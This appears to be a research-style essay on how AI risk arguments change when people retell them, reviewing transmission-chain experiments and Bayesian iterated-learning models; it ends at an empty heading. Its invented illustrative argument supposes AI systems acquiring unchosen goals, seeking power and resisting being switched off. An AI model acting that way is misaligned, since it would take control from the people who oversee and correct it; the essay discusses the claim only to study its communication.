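# Does retelling make AI risk arguments more alarming or more familiar?

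## What can change when an AI risk argument is retold

Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how a message changes as one person retells it to another, using stories, urban legends and, more recently, warnings about hazards such as nuclear power. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could one day gain power over people, and this argument may also pass through several people before it reaches a voter or official. Research on how people share bad news suggests that retelling will make the argument more alarming. Research on memory and learning suggests instead that retelling will turn it into something listeners already had in mind, such as a worry about jobs.

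The argument itself can be quite short. Here is an invented version, for illustration only:

> Companies are building AI systems that can carry out long projects with little supervision. Developers train these systems by rewarding results, which may give the systems goals that nobody chose. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable system could try to gain power over people and resist attempts to switch it off. Tests catch some of this behaviour, and researchers are working on better ones. But if a system more capable than its overseers gained control, people might never get it back.

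Suppose four people each retell it in three sentences:

| | More alarmed | Calmer |
|---|---|---|
| Same threat | AI companies are building machines that will take power away from people. The machines will fight any attempt to switch them off. Once they are in charge, nobody will get control back. | A very capable AI system might pick up goals nobody chose and try to gain power over people. Tests already catch some of this behaviour. Researchers are working on better ones. |
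| Jobs instead | AI companies are building machines that will do away with most people's jobs. Whole towns will have no work. Nobody has a plan for the people who lose out. | AI might replace some of the people who do office work. Earlier machines did the same, and most workers found other jobs. Governments are paying for retraining. |

A retelling can change how alarming a message is without changing which danger it describes, and vice versa. Debate about AI warnings often confuses the two. For instance, a complaint that the press "watered down" a warning can mean that the coverage sounded less worried, or that readers came away thinking about a different problem. If an argument about AI takeover is retold as a more alarmed warning about jobs, someone scoring its tone would record an increase in alarm, even though nothing of the takeover argument remains.

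Researchers can measure what information a message contains separately from how favourably it presents a hazard. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, recorded each message's content (which pieces of information it contained) and used an independent coding scheme for its signal (whether it gave a favourable or unfavourable view of the hazard). Surveys can make a similar distinction in what people believe about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, an experiment from April 2025, showed people headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A factor analysis, which looks for survey answers that rise and fall together, separated worry about existential risks from worry about immediate ones. A questionnaire can therefore measure which danger someone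 is thinking about as well as how worried they are.

### Three claims about AI

The takeover claim is that AI systems could gain power over people against their developers' intentions. The misuse claim is that people will do harm with AI, for example by fraud, cyberattack or propaganda. The job-loss claim is that AI will replace many workers. These claims roughly match the risk categories in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. IISD's summary of the review, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists the categories as malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks (which include effects on labour markets).

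"Loss of control" is somewhat broader than takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it to pursue their own goals. The takeover claim fits the active cases best. According to both documents, the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to cause a full loss of control. A faithful retelling therefore keeps the word "could", which the alarmed retelling in the table replaces with "will" throughout.

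Experts also give both calm and alarming versions of the job-loss claim. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

A small change can turn one claim into another. In the illustrative argument, the takeover claim depends on the sentence about goals that nobody chose. If a reteller forgets that sentence, the rest still makes sense, but a listener may assume that the system's owner is the one who wants all the money and influence, which makes it a claim about misuse. If the reteller remembers only the opening sentence, about systems that carry out long projects with little supervision, the natural worry is that the people who used to do that work will lose their jobs. Even the phrase "AI could take over" can mean taking over the world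 or taking over the listener's job.

### Chains and priors

The standard way to study this kind of change is a transmission chain, an experiment in which one person's retelling becomes the next person's source. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compares it to the telephone game: a first participant receives a short story and repeats it to a second, who repeats it to a third, and so on. Stubbersfield (2022) notes in a review that the design is also called a diffusion chain or serial reproduction chain. Researchers typically run a dozen or more chains from the same starting text, since the message in any single chain could change by chance, and then compare the messages at each position. If they started with the illustrative argument, they would code each message for how alarming it is and for which of the three claims it makes.

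The method is artificial in at least two ways. Acerbi points out that participants usually have to pass the story on, whereas people outside the laboratory can drop the subject. Each participant also hears the story from only one other person. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a methods article from November 2024, concedes that real learners often have several sources, but defends the simple chain as a way to isolate the effect of one variable.

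Retelling chains are a case of iterated learning, in which each learner infers something from the previous learner's output. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the method back at least to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 had participants reproduce a story or picture from memory and gave each reproduction to the next person. Later modellers described each participant as starting from a prior, the probability a listener gives to a claim or interpretation before hearing the message.

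A listener's prior expectations can outweigh the words they hear. Suppose a listener catches only the words "AI could take over", and beforehand would have given such a remark an 80% chance of being about jobs and a 20% chance of being about AI taking power. Suppose also that the words are twice as likely to come from someone talking about power as from someone talking about jobs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies 0.2 by 2 and 0.8 by 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The power reading gets 0.4 / 1.2, or one third, so the listener still thinks the speaker was probably talking about jobs.

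Listeners also have priors about whether a claim is true, and these probably affect a retelling differently from priors about what a message means. Someone may understand the takeover claim but consider it far-fetched. That person has no particular reason to turn it into a story about jobs. They are more likely to keep the threat and add reassurances, which changes how alarming the retelling is but not the danger it describes.

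### Counting alarm

For alarm, the usual measure in chain experiments on risk is the share of negative statements: the number of negative statements in a message divided by the number of negative plus positive statements. With n⁻ for the negative count and n⁺ for the positive count,

share = n⁻ / (n⁻ + n⁺).

People leave out neutral statements when they retell an argument. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) coded a statement about nuclear power as negative if it mentioned a harm, offered an anecdote of danger, described someone avoiding the risk or gave the writer's own judgement that nuclear power is dangerous. It coded benefits, safeguards and endorsements as positive.

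Under those rules, the illustrative argument has three negative sentences, one positive (the one about tests) and one neutral, so it scores 75%. Both alarmed retellings have three negative sentences and no positive ones, so each scores 100%. Both calmer retellings have one negative and two positive, so each scores 33%. Because the takeover and jobs versions get identical scores, a researcher who had only these numbers could tell that a message had become more or less alarming, but not that half of the retellings had changed the subject.

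The share of negative statements also doesn't measure how severe they are. Under the nuclear coding rules, "Remember Chernobyl?" counts as one negative statement, and so does a general remark about radioactive waste. For AI, a sentence about accountants losing work would count the same as one about humanity permanently losing control. The share could therefore rise along a chain even if the retellings went from describing a catastrophe to describing an inconvenience.

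The share of negative statements can also rise while the number of warnings falls. Suppose a message has 10 negative and 10 positive statements, a share of 50%. If 4 negative statements and 1 positive statement remain after several retellings, the share is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, although six of the ten warnings have disappeared. The share depends only on the ratio between the two counts, so it rises whenever a larger fraction of the warnings survives than of the reassurances, in this case 40% against 10%. Losing a single statement can also change the share more as messages get shorter. If the next person forgets the one remaining reassurance, the share goes from 80% to 100% even though no one has added a warning.

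In the experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues on the antibacterial agent triclosan, the numbers of positive and negative statements both fell along the chain, but the positive number fell faster. The abstract of *Bad News Has Wings* reports that messages contained "more negative statements" the more often people passed them on, but Jagiello and Hills tested the proportion of negative statements along their chains, not the number. Counts can't show whether four warnings and one reassurance frighten a listener more than ten of each, and both teams also had participants rate the danger.

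### Two predictions and a third position

Amplification is the prediction that a message becomes more alarming as people retell it, because people notice, remember or pass on bad news more than good news (negativity bias). Attenuation toward priors is the prediction that a message loses what is unfamiliar and moves toward what its listeners already expected. Moussaïd and colleagues take a third position, that tellers shift a message toward their own view of the danger, making it more alarming if they are worried and more reassuring if they are not.

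Amplification and attenuation toward priors conflict when the audience expects little harm from AI. Amplification predicts that a message will become more alarming, but not which danger it will end up describing. Attenuation toward priors makes predictions about both the alarm and the danger, since listeners have expectations about how worrying AI is and what the worry is. If an audience already sees AI as a grave threat to employment, both accounts predict that the illustrative argument will become more alarming, and attenuation toward priors also predicts that it will end up being about jobs. If an audience expects little harm, a negativity bias would raise the share of negative statements and the listeners' priors would lower it. To find out which effect is stronger, an experimenter would have to measure what participants believed beforehand and record the danger in each message along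 with the share.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have run a chain experiment with AI takeover arguments. Eleven searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web on 6 December 2026 found no published example, but they could have missed an unpublished study or one that describes its method in unusual terms.

Several studies come close to testing how retelling changes AI risk arguments. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of around 570 people in total. Each participant saw one of eleven texts, including a control, and estimated before and after reading how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. The polls used AI risk arguments, but participants didn't have to retell them. On job loss, *Study: How Non-Experts Share Information About Technology Risks* (University of Florida, 2022) reports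 research by Jay Hmielowski and colleagues on how the framing of AI's economic threat affects whether people share information about it online. That research did not include a chain of retellings.

The closest study, *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), used language models instead of people. A model wrote an argument for a given position on a proposition, and a second call to the same model inferred the position from the text. One of the 112 propositions was "The use of AI should be abandoned". The relay had only two steps, and it measured how strongly a text supported or opposed the proposition, so an argument for abandoning AI would get the same score whether it was based on fear of takeover, fraud or unemployment. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used much longer chains, of 100 language-model retellings each, on texts about subjects such as a library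 renovation and artificial sweeteners.

Any forecast of how people will retell AI takeover arguments must therefore rely on experiments about other hazards, none of which is a close match. Nuclear power resembles AI takeover in the scale of the feared disaster, but most people had heard arguments about it long before they joined an experiment. Triclosan, an antibacterial agent, was new to all but one of the participants, as the takeover argument may be to many listeners, but its risks are unlike those of a system that could seize power.

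## The case that retelling makes warnings more alarming

A slight preference for bad news can change a message a lot if every reteller shares it. Suppose a warning about AI starts with equal numbers of negative and positive statements, and each negative statement has a 70% chance of surviving a retelling while each positive one has a 60% chance. Every retelling then multiplies the ratio of negative to positive statements by about 7/6. After five retellings the ratio is roughly 2.2 to 1, so about 68% of the remaining statements are negative. These rates are made up, but the case for amplification relies on this kind of compounding.

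Hills (2018), in *The Dark Side of Information Proliferation*, compares retelling to natural selection. People can't notice, remember and repeat everything, so some information is lost each time a message is passed on, and information about benefits is lost more easily than information about risks. Hills expects social media to strengthen the effect, because more messages compete for attention and each one travels between people faster.

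The usual explanation for the preference is that wrongly ignoring a warning may kill someone, while wrongly believing one may waste only a little time. In *Negatively-biased credulity and the cultural evolution of beliefs*, Fessler and colleagues (2014) argue that natural selection therefore made people more willing to believe claims about hazards than claims about benefits. They found this bias in two American studies, most strongly among people who thought the world was dangerous.

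### Three routes to a more negative message

The simplest way retelling could make warnings more alarming is that stories with alarming details survive it better, and several experiments support this. Acerbi ran 120 chains of three people, half starting with a neutral story and half with the same story with one detail made negative. Retellers preserved more of the story when it contained the negative detail. Another 120 chains gave the same result for a detail about a threat. Acerbi didn't test positive details, so they might have helped too. But *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* reports that negative emotional information was one of the strongest aids to transmission in its stories, while positive emotional information gave no such advantage.

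A message can also become more negative because people read ambiguous statements as bad news. One statement in the illustrative argument about AI takeover is that tests catch some of the power-seeking behaviour. Most readers would probably find this mildly reassuring, but it also implies that the tests miss the rest. If a reteller writes "tests don't catch all of it", the argument's only positive statement becomes negative, and the negative share rises from 75% to 100% even though the facts haven't changed.

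In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) passed a story with clearly positive, clearly negative and ambiguous events down 92 chains of four people. Negative events survived better than positive ones, and retellers interpreted the ambiguous events increasingly negatively. Where more of the negative events survived, people also interpreted the ambiguous ones more negatively. Bebbington and colleagues take this as a sign of one general bias. Context could also explain it, since people who read a story that has kept its negative events have reason to expect that the ambiguous ones are negative too.

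The researchers had also predicted that anxious people would show a stronger bias, but they didn't. The introduction to a 2017 journal club discussion of the experiment on Cognition and Culture explains that participants watched videos designed to raise or lower their anxiety. One commenter, Thomas Müller, noted that the experiment had no neutral-mood group for comparison, but conceded that even raising anxiety rather than lowering it had made no difference. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reports the opposite of the predicted effect. So people probably don't need to be frightened to make a message more alarming when they retell it, and calming them down may not help.

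Another commenter, Piers Kelly, asked what would have happened if participants had been told the story was true. Bad events make for a better plot, so people retelling fiction have a reason besides danger to keep them. This objection matters for AI warnings, which people usually pass on as fact. It applies less to experiments that start from news articles.

Retellers also add negative statements of their own. Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim ran ten experiments, with 11,000 participants in total, on how people summarise news for one another. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News*, opinions replaced facts as people retold a story, and each retelling tended to be more negative than the last. Grigorian and Ngoh (2022) explain in *Playing the Broken Phone Game* that this happened even when the original had no negative content, so the survival of negative statements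 from the original can't explain the result.

The effect was strongest when retellers believed they knew much more than their audience. They wanted to guide their listeners, and criticism was a way to get attention. They may also have benefited from it. Stubbersfield cites research in which people judged a source more competent if it mentioned a threat.

But a retelling can become more negative without becoming more alarming. In an interview with Grigorian and Ngoh, Melumad and colleagues imagine two groups retelling an official report on vaccines. Supporters of vaccination turn it into dire warnings about the disease, while opponents turn it into dismissals of the threat. Both versions are more negative in tone, but only the supporters' version is more alarming about the disease. Someone could similarly retell the takeover argument as a complaint about researchers who exaggerate to attract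 funding. That retelling would get a more negative sentiment score, though a listener might come away less worried about AI.

Not all the evidence supports a general negativity bias, either. Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke, in *Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings*, found across 19,086 retellings that people kept stories roughly as positive or negative as they had been. But the study used stories, and the case for amplification is mainly about hazards.

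### Nuclear power and food additives

Jagiello and Hills ran the most direct test of whether some hazards are more likely to be amplified than others. They compared food additives with nuclear power, which is a dread risk, meaning a danger that people see as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. Participants dreaded nuclear power more. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average concern was 48 for a new nuclear plant near their home and 36 for an increase in food additives.

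The 154 participants, mostly in their early twenties, formed 14 chains, seven on each topic. The first person in each chain read four articles, about 1,500 words in total, that balanced the topic's dangers against its advantages. The second to fifth people each saw only the message before theirs. The chain then split into two branches. The sixth person in one branch received only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other also received the four original articles. Two more people continued each branch.

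Everyone rated the danger before reading and again after writing. The experimenter, who knew the hypothesis, counted the positive and negative statements in each message, and so did five helpers who didn't know it. The two sets of counts agreed closely.

| | Nuclear power | Food additives |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of negative statements | 74% | 65% |
| Chance that a statement was new | 45% | 37% |
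| Chance that a statement vanished | 37% | 35% |
| Chance that a statement was distorted | 43% | 46% |
| Significant change in negative share along the chain? | Yes (p = 0.001) | No (p = 0.22 and 0.23 in the two branches) |

At a typical step, people dropped more than a third of the statements and changed the meaning of many they kept. But the rates at which they dropped, changed and added statements showed no statistically significant differences between topics, so the nuclear messages weren't more negative simply because people rewrote them more. The difference must have come from which statements people kept, changed or added. The published rates don't separate negative statements from positive ones, so we can't tell from them how much keeping, changing and adding statements each contributed.

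### Does dread speed up amplification?

Jagiello and Hills concluded that messages about high-dread topics become negative faster. In his later article, Hills called amplification "substantially larger" for dread risks. The statistics support this less strongly than the wording suggests.

The negative share changed significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food chains. This doesn't show that the two topics behaved differently, because the gap between a result that just reaches significance and one that just misses it may be tiny. The relevant test is for an interaction between dread and chain position, which would mean that the gap between the topics grows as messages are passed on. That interaction was not significant (p = 0.622).

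Averaged over every position in the chain, the nuclear messages were significantly more negative than the food additive messages. This gap could arise if the first person to read the nuclear articles wrote a more negative summary than the first person to read about food additives, and the two topics then changed at the same rate. In that case, dread would affect how alarming a message is, but not how quickly retelling makes it more alarming.

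The missing interaction isn't good evidence against an effect of dread, though. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The main test also treated all 154 messages as separate observations, although most of their writers had just read another message in the same chain, so the effective sample is smaller than 154. The nuclear result appears in both branches partly because the branches share their first five messages.

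Participants' own ratings of the danger rose by an average of 13 points out of 100 during the task, and the rise was about as large for food additives as for nuclear power (p = 0.806).

Even a significant interaction would not have shown that dread was the cause, because the experiment had only one topic of each kind, and nuclear power and food additives differ in much besides dread. As Jagiello and Hills acknowledge, their question about nuclear power described a plant near the participant's home, while their question about food additives concerned the whole country. More chains on the same two topics would not show which difference mattered. An experimenter would need to test several dreaded hazards and several mundane ones.

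### How much of the negativity comes from the previous message

The best predictor of how negative a message would be was how negative the previous message had been. Across both topics, Jagiello and Hills estimated this equation, with every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1:

negativity passed on = 0.381 + 0.565 × negativity received + 0.188 × initial view of the danger − 0.362 × prior knowledge

If the negative share of the message a reader receives is 10 percentage points higher, the equation predicts that the negative share of the reader's own message will be about 5.7 points higher. Together, the three predictors account for 46% of the variation between messages.

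Applying the equation repeatedly gives an idea of what happens over a long chain, although Jagiello and Hills didn't use it that way. Suppose every reteller initially rates the danger at 50 out of 100 and their own knowledge at 30. A balanced message, 50% negative, becomes 65% negative after one retelling, 73% after two and 78% after three, then levels off at about 84%. A message that starts out entirely negative falls towards the same level.

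With better-informed retellers, who rate their knowledge at 60, the level is 59%. The illustrative takeover argument starts at 75%, so the equation predicts that less-informed retellers would make it more alarming and better-informed ones would make it calmer. This is arithmetic on data about nuclear power and food additives, so it isn't a forecast for AI. But it shows a limit on the amplification case that the experiment's title, *Bad News Has Wings*, doesn't convey. The chains started from balanced articles, which left plenty of room for the negative share to rise, whereas many AI warnings start out mostly negative.

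### Why knowledge protects opinions more clearly than messages

People who said they knew more about a topic wrote less negative messages and changed their opinions less. Jagiello and Hills also found that knowledge weakened the influence of a negative message on the reader's opinion (p = 0.046). The correlation between the negativity participants received and the rise in their perceived risk was 0.54 among the least knowledgeable third and 0.34 among the most knowledgeable third. The equivalent effect on the messages people wrote was not significant (p = 0.09).

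One plausible reason is that people can doubt a message and still have little else to draw on when they retell it. A physics student who reads a frightening message about reactors may decide that it is exaggerated. But when she writes her own message, the one she read is most of her material, so her summary will be frightening too unless she adds reassurances from memory. The next reader sees the warning without her doubts.

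Noise may explain part of the contrast as well. For nuclear power, the estimated effect of knowledge was almost the same size on messages (−0.221) as on changes of opinion (−0.216), but only the effect on opinions was significant. One statement can greatly change the negative share of a short message, which makes an effect on messages harder to detect. The two interaction p-values also fall on either side of the conventional 0.05 cutoff, so it would be a mistake to conclude that knowledge protects opinions but has no effect on messages.

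The "knowledgeable" participants were the third who rated their own knowledge highest, with scores from 39 to 71 out of 100. The questionnaire described scores of 40 to 60 as having read more than five articles or one book. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how specialists retell warnings. People who choose to read about nuclear power may also differ from others in ways that affect what they write, such as liking the technology.

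### Showing people the original again

The chains forked at the sixth reader to test whether showing people the source reduces distortion. Across both topics, sixth readers who saw the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who saw only the previous message. The statements of those who saw the articles were also more likely to be new (78%, compared with 41%).

Reintroducing the articles had less effect on tone. On nuclear power, sixth readers who had the articles still wrote more negative messages than the first readers in the chains (p = 0.004), and their messages didn't differ significantly from those of sixth readers without the articles (p = 0.157). Jagiello and Hills call re-exposure "ineffectual", which is too strong because a comparison between seven messages and seven others could have missed a moderate benefit. On food additives, there was no significant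 rise in negativity for the articles to reverse.

The comparison with the first readers is more informative, because both groups had read the same four articles but the sixth readers had also read a message from another participant. That message appears to have affected how they used the articles. Jagiello and Hills suggest that people give extra weight to what their peers tell them, and then look to the articles for confirmation of the bad news. Melumad and colleagues got a similar result with news stories. According to Grigorian and Ngoh, access to the original reduced the drift towards negative opinion but didn't prevent it.

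If this holds for AI, linking to the original argument would do more to clarify which danger it describes than to restore its tone. A reader who had heard that "AI will take over" and assumed this meant taking jobs could learn from the source that it meant taking power. They might then retell the takeover argument accurately but still leave out every reassurance.

### Is AI takeover a dread risk?

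The idea of dread risk comes from research on why people fear some hazards more than the statistics justify. Kasperson and colleagues (1988), an early source for the theory that social processes amplify risk, note that experts often focus on probability and damage when they estimate risk, while the public also cares about whether a risk is voluntary, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and how catastrophic it could be. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, groups such features into two factors, dread and the unknown. A summary table in Sacramento State's *Honors 101* uses nuclear power as its example of a dreaded hazard and genetically engineered food as its example of an unknown one.

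Applied to AI, the argument for amplification is:

1. The takeover claim describes a danger that is uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and fatal.
2. Listeners who understand the claim see the danger that way.
3. People make warnings about dread risks more alarming as they retell them.
4. So people will make takeover warnings more alarming as they retell them.

Premise 1 is mostly true by definition. A system that resists attempts to switch it off is uncontrollable. The danger is involuntary for nearly everyone, because a few companies decide what to build and the rest of the world shares the consequences. It is catastrophic because it would affect everyone at once, perhaps permanently. The table's other signs of dread, such as a high risk to future generations, also fit. "Fatal" fits least well, because the illustrative argument mentions no deaths and people could lose control of their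 future and still be alive. Versions of the claim that predict human extinction meet all four conditions.

Premise 2 is less secure, because dread depends on how people see a hazard. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community* (2026) describes AI as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but this refers to AI in general. A listener who assumes that someone can always shut the AI down will understand the takeover claim and still see the danger as controllable.

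Someone who gives AI takeover only a 1% chance might still repeat a warning about it. In transmission chain studies, Blaine and Boyer (2018), *Origins of sinister rumors*, found that people preferred to pass on information about threats, even very unlikely ones, and that a general bias towards negative or emotional material didn't explain this preference. The finding may not extend to people who think AI takeover belongs in science fiction, since they may not regard it as a threat at all.

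Premise 3 is an extrapolation. Its evidence comparing levels of dread comes from seven chains about nuclear power, and those chains didn't show that dread made the negative share rise faster. The articles also described Chernobyl and Fukushima, and a reteller could remind people of either disaster just by naming it. No AI takeover has happened, so retellers have to explain how one would work or borrow an image from a film.

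A takeover would also rank high on Slovic's other factor, the unknown. The danger is new, its effects are delayed, and scientists disagree about it. The nuclear chains can't show how people retell a warning about something so unfamiliar. Jagiello and Hills proposed repeating their experiment with made-up hazards that have the features of a dread risk, so that no participant has already heard the alarming version. Giving a takeover argument to people who had never come across one would be close to that experiment.

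## The case that retelling pulls messages toward what listeners expect

A listener who has never heard the takeover argument has to make sense of it using ideas they already have. If they miss part of it, they will probably fill the gap with something familiar. The next person then hears a more familiar version and may fill further gaps in the same way.

Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, proved a formal version of this intuition. They were studying how languages change when each generation learns from the one before, but the proof applies to anything people infer from each other's words. It assumes that everyone in the chain has the same prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. It also assumes sampling listeners, who adopt a belief with its updated probability. For example, a listener who is 70% sure that a speaker meant job loss has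 a 70% chance of passing on the job-loss claim. If the chain is long enough, the probability that the last listener holds a claim is its prior probability, whatever the first message said.

### A chain with three claims

Suppose every listener thinks there is a 60% chance that a warning about AI will be about job loss, a 30% chance that it will be about misuse and a 10% chance that it will be about takeover. These numbers are made up, though surveys can give some idea of the real ones. Suppose also that tellers sometimes garble the message, so that whichever claim a teller means, the listener hears it 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time.

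Suppose a listener hears the takeover claim. The teller may have meant takeover and put it clearly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Or the teller may have meant job loss and garbled it (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06), or meant misuse and garbled it (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03). The total is 0.17, so the listener gives takeover a probability of 0.08 / 0.17, or 47%. Even a listener who heard the words correctly will think it more likely than not that the teller meant something else.

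A listener who hears one of the other claims is very unlikely to end up with takeover. The probability is 0.01 / 0.52, or 2%, after hearing about job loss, and 0.01 / 0.31, or 3%, after hearing about misuse. If the first teller means takeover, the first listener therefore adopts it with probability

0.8 × 0.471 + 0.1 × 0.019 + 0.1 × 0.032 = 0.382.

Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the chain (rounding means that some rows don't add up to exactly 100%):

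| | Takeover | Job loss | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teller | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After one listener | 38% | 39% | 22% |
| After two | 19% | 53% | 29% |
| After three | 13% | 57% | 30% |
| Long run | 10% | 60% | 30% |

Most of the shift toward what listeners expect happens in the first retelling. The probability that the message is about takeover starts 90 percentage points above its prior and falls by 62 points after one retelling. By then the message is slightly more likely to be about job loss than takeover, although nobody has tried to change the subject.

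The long-run figures describe many chains taken together. A single chain never settles on one claim, because each listener may misunderstand the previous person. When the teller has job loss in mind, the listener has a 7% chance of coming away with takeover, so takeover warnings would keep reappearing in chains that had lost them. In the long run, they would be as common in chains that started with job loss as in chains that started with takeover.

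### Why the chain ends at the prior

The proof that the prior is stable takes one line. Let p(i) be the prior probability of claim i, P(d | j) the probability that a listener hears d when the teller means claim j, and P(i | d) the probability that a listener who hears d adopts claim i. Suppose the tellers' claims already follow the prior. The probability that the next listener adopts claim i is then

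Σ_d Σ_j P(i | d) P(d | j) p(j) = Σ_d P(i | d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d | i) p(i) = p(i).

The first step sums over everything the teller might have meant, which gives the overall probability P(d) of hearing d. The second step is Bayes' rule. The last step works because a listener always hears something, so the probabilities P(d | i) add up to one over all d.

The three-claim example shows the same thing. If 10% of tellers mean takeover, 30% misuse and 60% job loss, then 17% of listeners hear takeover, 31% hear misuse and 52% hear job loss. Of all listeners, 8% hear takeover and adopt it, while 1% hear misuse and 1% hear job loss but adopt takeover. In total, 10% of listeners adopt takeover, the same as the share of tellers who meant it.

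This only shows that a chain stays at the prior once it gets there. To show that it gets there from any starting point, Griffiths and Kalish used a standard result about Markov chains, sequences where each step depends only on the one before, in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). A Markov chain with a finite number of states always approaches the same stable distribution if every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't move through them in a fixed cycle. Intuitively, the first message influences the chain only once, while the prior influences it again at every listener.

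The condition fails if tellers are always perfectly clear, because listeners would then never mistake one claim for another, and a takeover warning would survive every retelling. At the opposite extreme, a listener gives takeover a prior of exactly zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the claim would stop at that listener however well the teller explained it.

### Clear messages drift more slowly

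The theorem doesn't specify how long the chain has to be. Griffiths and Kalish found that the chain approaches the prior faster when each message carries less information. If tellers in the three-claim example get their meaning across 95% of the time instead of 80%, the takeover claim still has a probability of 47% after three listeners. It falls below 13% after 12 listeners, compared with three at the 80% rate.

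How quickly the chain approaches the prior depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of probabilities for moving from one claim to another. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and corresponds to the prior itself, which doesn't change. Each eigenvalue below 1 is the fraction of some part of the gap between the chain and the prior that remains after each listener, and the second-largest corresponds to the part that shrinks most slowly. With 80% accuracy, the second-largest is about 0.51, so the slowest part of the gap, which is mainly the balance between job loss and misuse, roughly halves with each listener. Takeover's excess over its prior shrinks faster, with a little under a third remaining each time.

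A chain can take a very long time to drift if each message is informative enough. Griffiths and Kalish simulated learners who chose among 260 toy languages. When each learner saw ten examples of the previous learner's language, some languages dominated for hundreds of generations, though the languages' long-run frequencies still matched the learners' prior.

For AI, this suggests that the full takeover argument should keep its meaning longer than a slogan. The phrase "AI could take over" gives a listener one ambiguous clue, while the five-sentence argument also mentions goals that nobody chose and resistance to being switched off. Someone who misses one of those details can still work out the subject from the other. But people shorten messages when they retell them, so later listeners have fewer clues to correct a misunderstanding. The drift could speed up along the chain as a result, which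 the simple model leaves out because it assumes that every teller is equally clear.

### Listeners who always choose the most likely claim

Griffiths and Kalish defend the assumption that listeners sample their interpretations by pointing to many experiments in which people's choices match the probabilities of the options. But a listener who thinks that a speaker probably meant job loss might simply assume that the speaker did. The theorem doesn't apply to chains of maximising listeners, who always choose the most probable interpretation.

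With the same priors and a 20% error rate, a maximising listener who hears the takeover claim compares 0.08 for takeover with 0.06 for job loss and 0.03 for misuse, and so adopts takeover. Listeners who hear either of the other two claims also believe what they heard. Claims therefore change only through garbling, which is equally likely to turn any claim into any other, so in the long run each claim has a probability of one third. For takeover, that is more than three times the prior.

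At a 40% error rate, each wrong claim has a 20% chance of reaching the listener. Someone who hears about takeover now compares 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for takeover with 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for job loss, and concludes that the teller meant job loss. Takeover disappears after a single retelling and never comes back. The switch happens at the error rate e for which the two explanations are equally likely:

0.1 × (1 − e) = 0.6 × e/2, so e = 0.25, or 25%.

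The equivalent threshold for misuse is 50%, because misuse has a higher prior.

| Total error rate | Sampling listeners, long run | Maximising listeners, long run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Job loss 60%, misuse 30%, takeover 10% | One third each |
| 40% | Job loss 60%, misuse 30%, takeover 10% | Job loss 67%, misuse 33%, takeover 0% |
| 60% | Job loss 60%, misuse 30%, takeover 10% | Job loss 100% |

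If people maximise, explaining AI takeover somewhat more clearly could decide whether the claim survives retelling, but if they sample, it would only delay the drift toward what listeners expect.

Griffiths and Kalish found a similar threshold in an example with two languages. Their example also includes remarks that fit both languages equally well, which gives the prior more influence. Suppose an audience considers only two claims, job loss at 60% and takeover at 40%. Half of the remarks they hear fit both claims, and they mishear 5% of the rest. Maximising listeners assign every ambiguous remark to job loss because it was more likely to begin with. Under the paper's formula, the long-run probability of job loss is then 0.525 / 0.55, or about 95%. This would be the same if job loss had started at 51% or 90%. Sampling listeners would end up at their prior, 60%.

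### How expectations change the level of alarm

Listeners also have expectations about how alarming a message will be. Here the natural model is one for quantities that vary along a scale, which Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, developed to explain how people remember the sizes of things. Someone with a blurred memory of an object can make a better guess by taking into account how large such objects usually are. On average, their reproduction will be

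k × what they saw + (1 − k) × what they expected,

where k is between 0 and 1. The noisier the memory, and the more confident the expectation, the smaller k is.

Suppose a warning scores 90 out of 100 for alarm, listeners expect warnings about AI to score 40, and k is 0.5. The average score falls to 65 after one retelling, 52.5 after two and about 46 after three. A reassuring message that starts at 10 rises to 25, then 32.5, then about 36. Sampling and maximising listeners both approach the same average here and differ only in how widely their messages vary around it. The prediction about alarm therefore depends less on which kind of listener is assumed than the prediction about which of three claims will survive.

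The regression equation from Jagiello and Hills' experiment has the same form, with a k of about 0.57. A negativity bias could explain why the share of negative statements levels off as high as 84% for less-informed readers, but the same numbers would appear if those readers expected messages about these hazards to be that negative. A rising share therefore isn't enough to show that people prefer bad news.

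### Bartlett's ghost story

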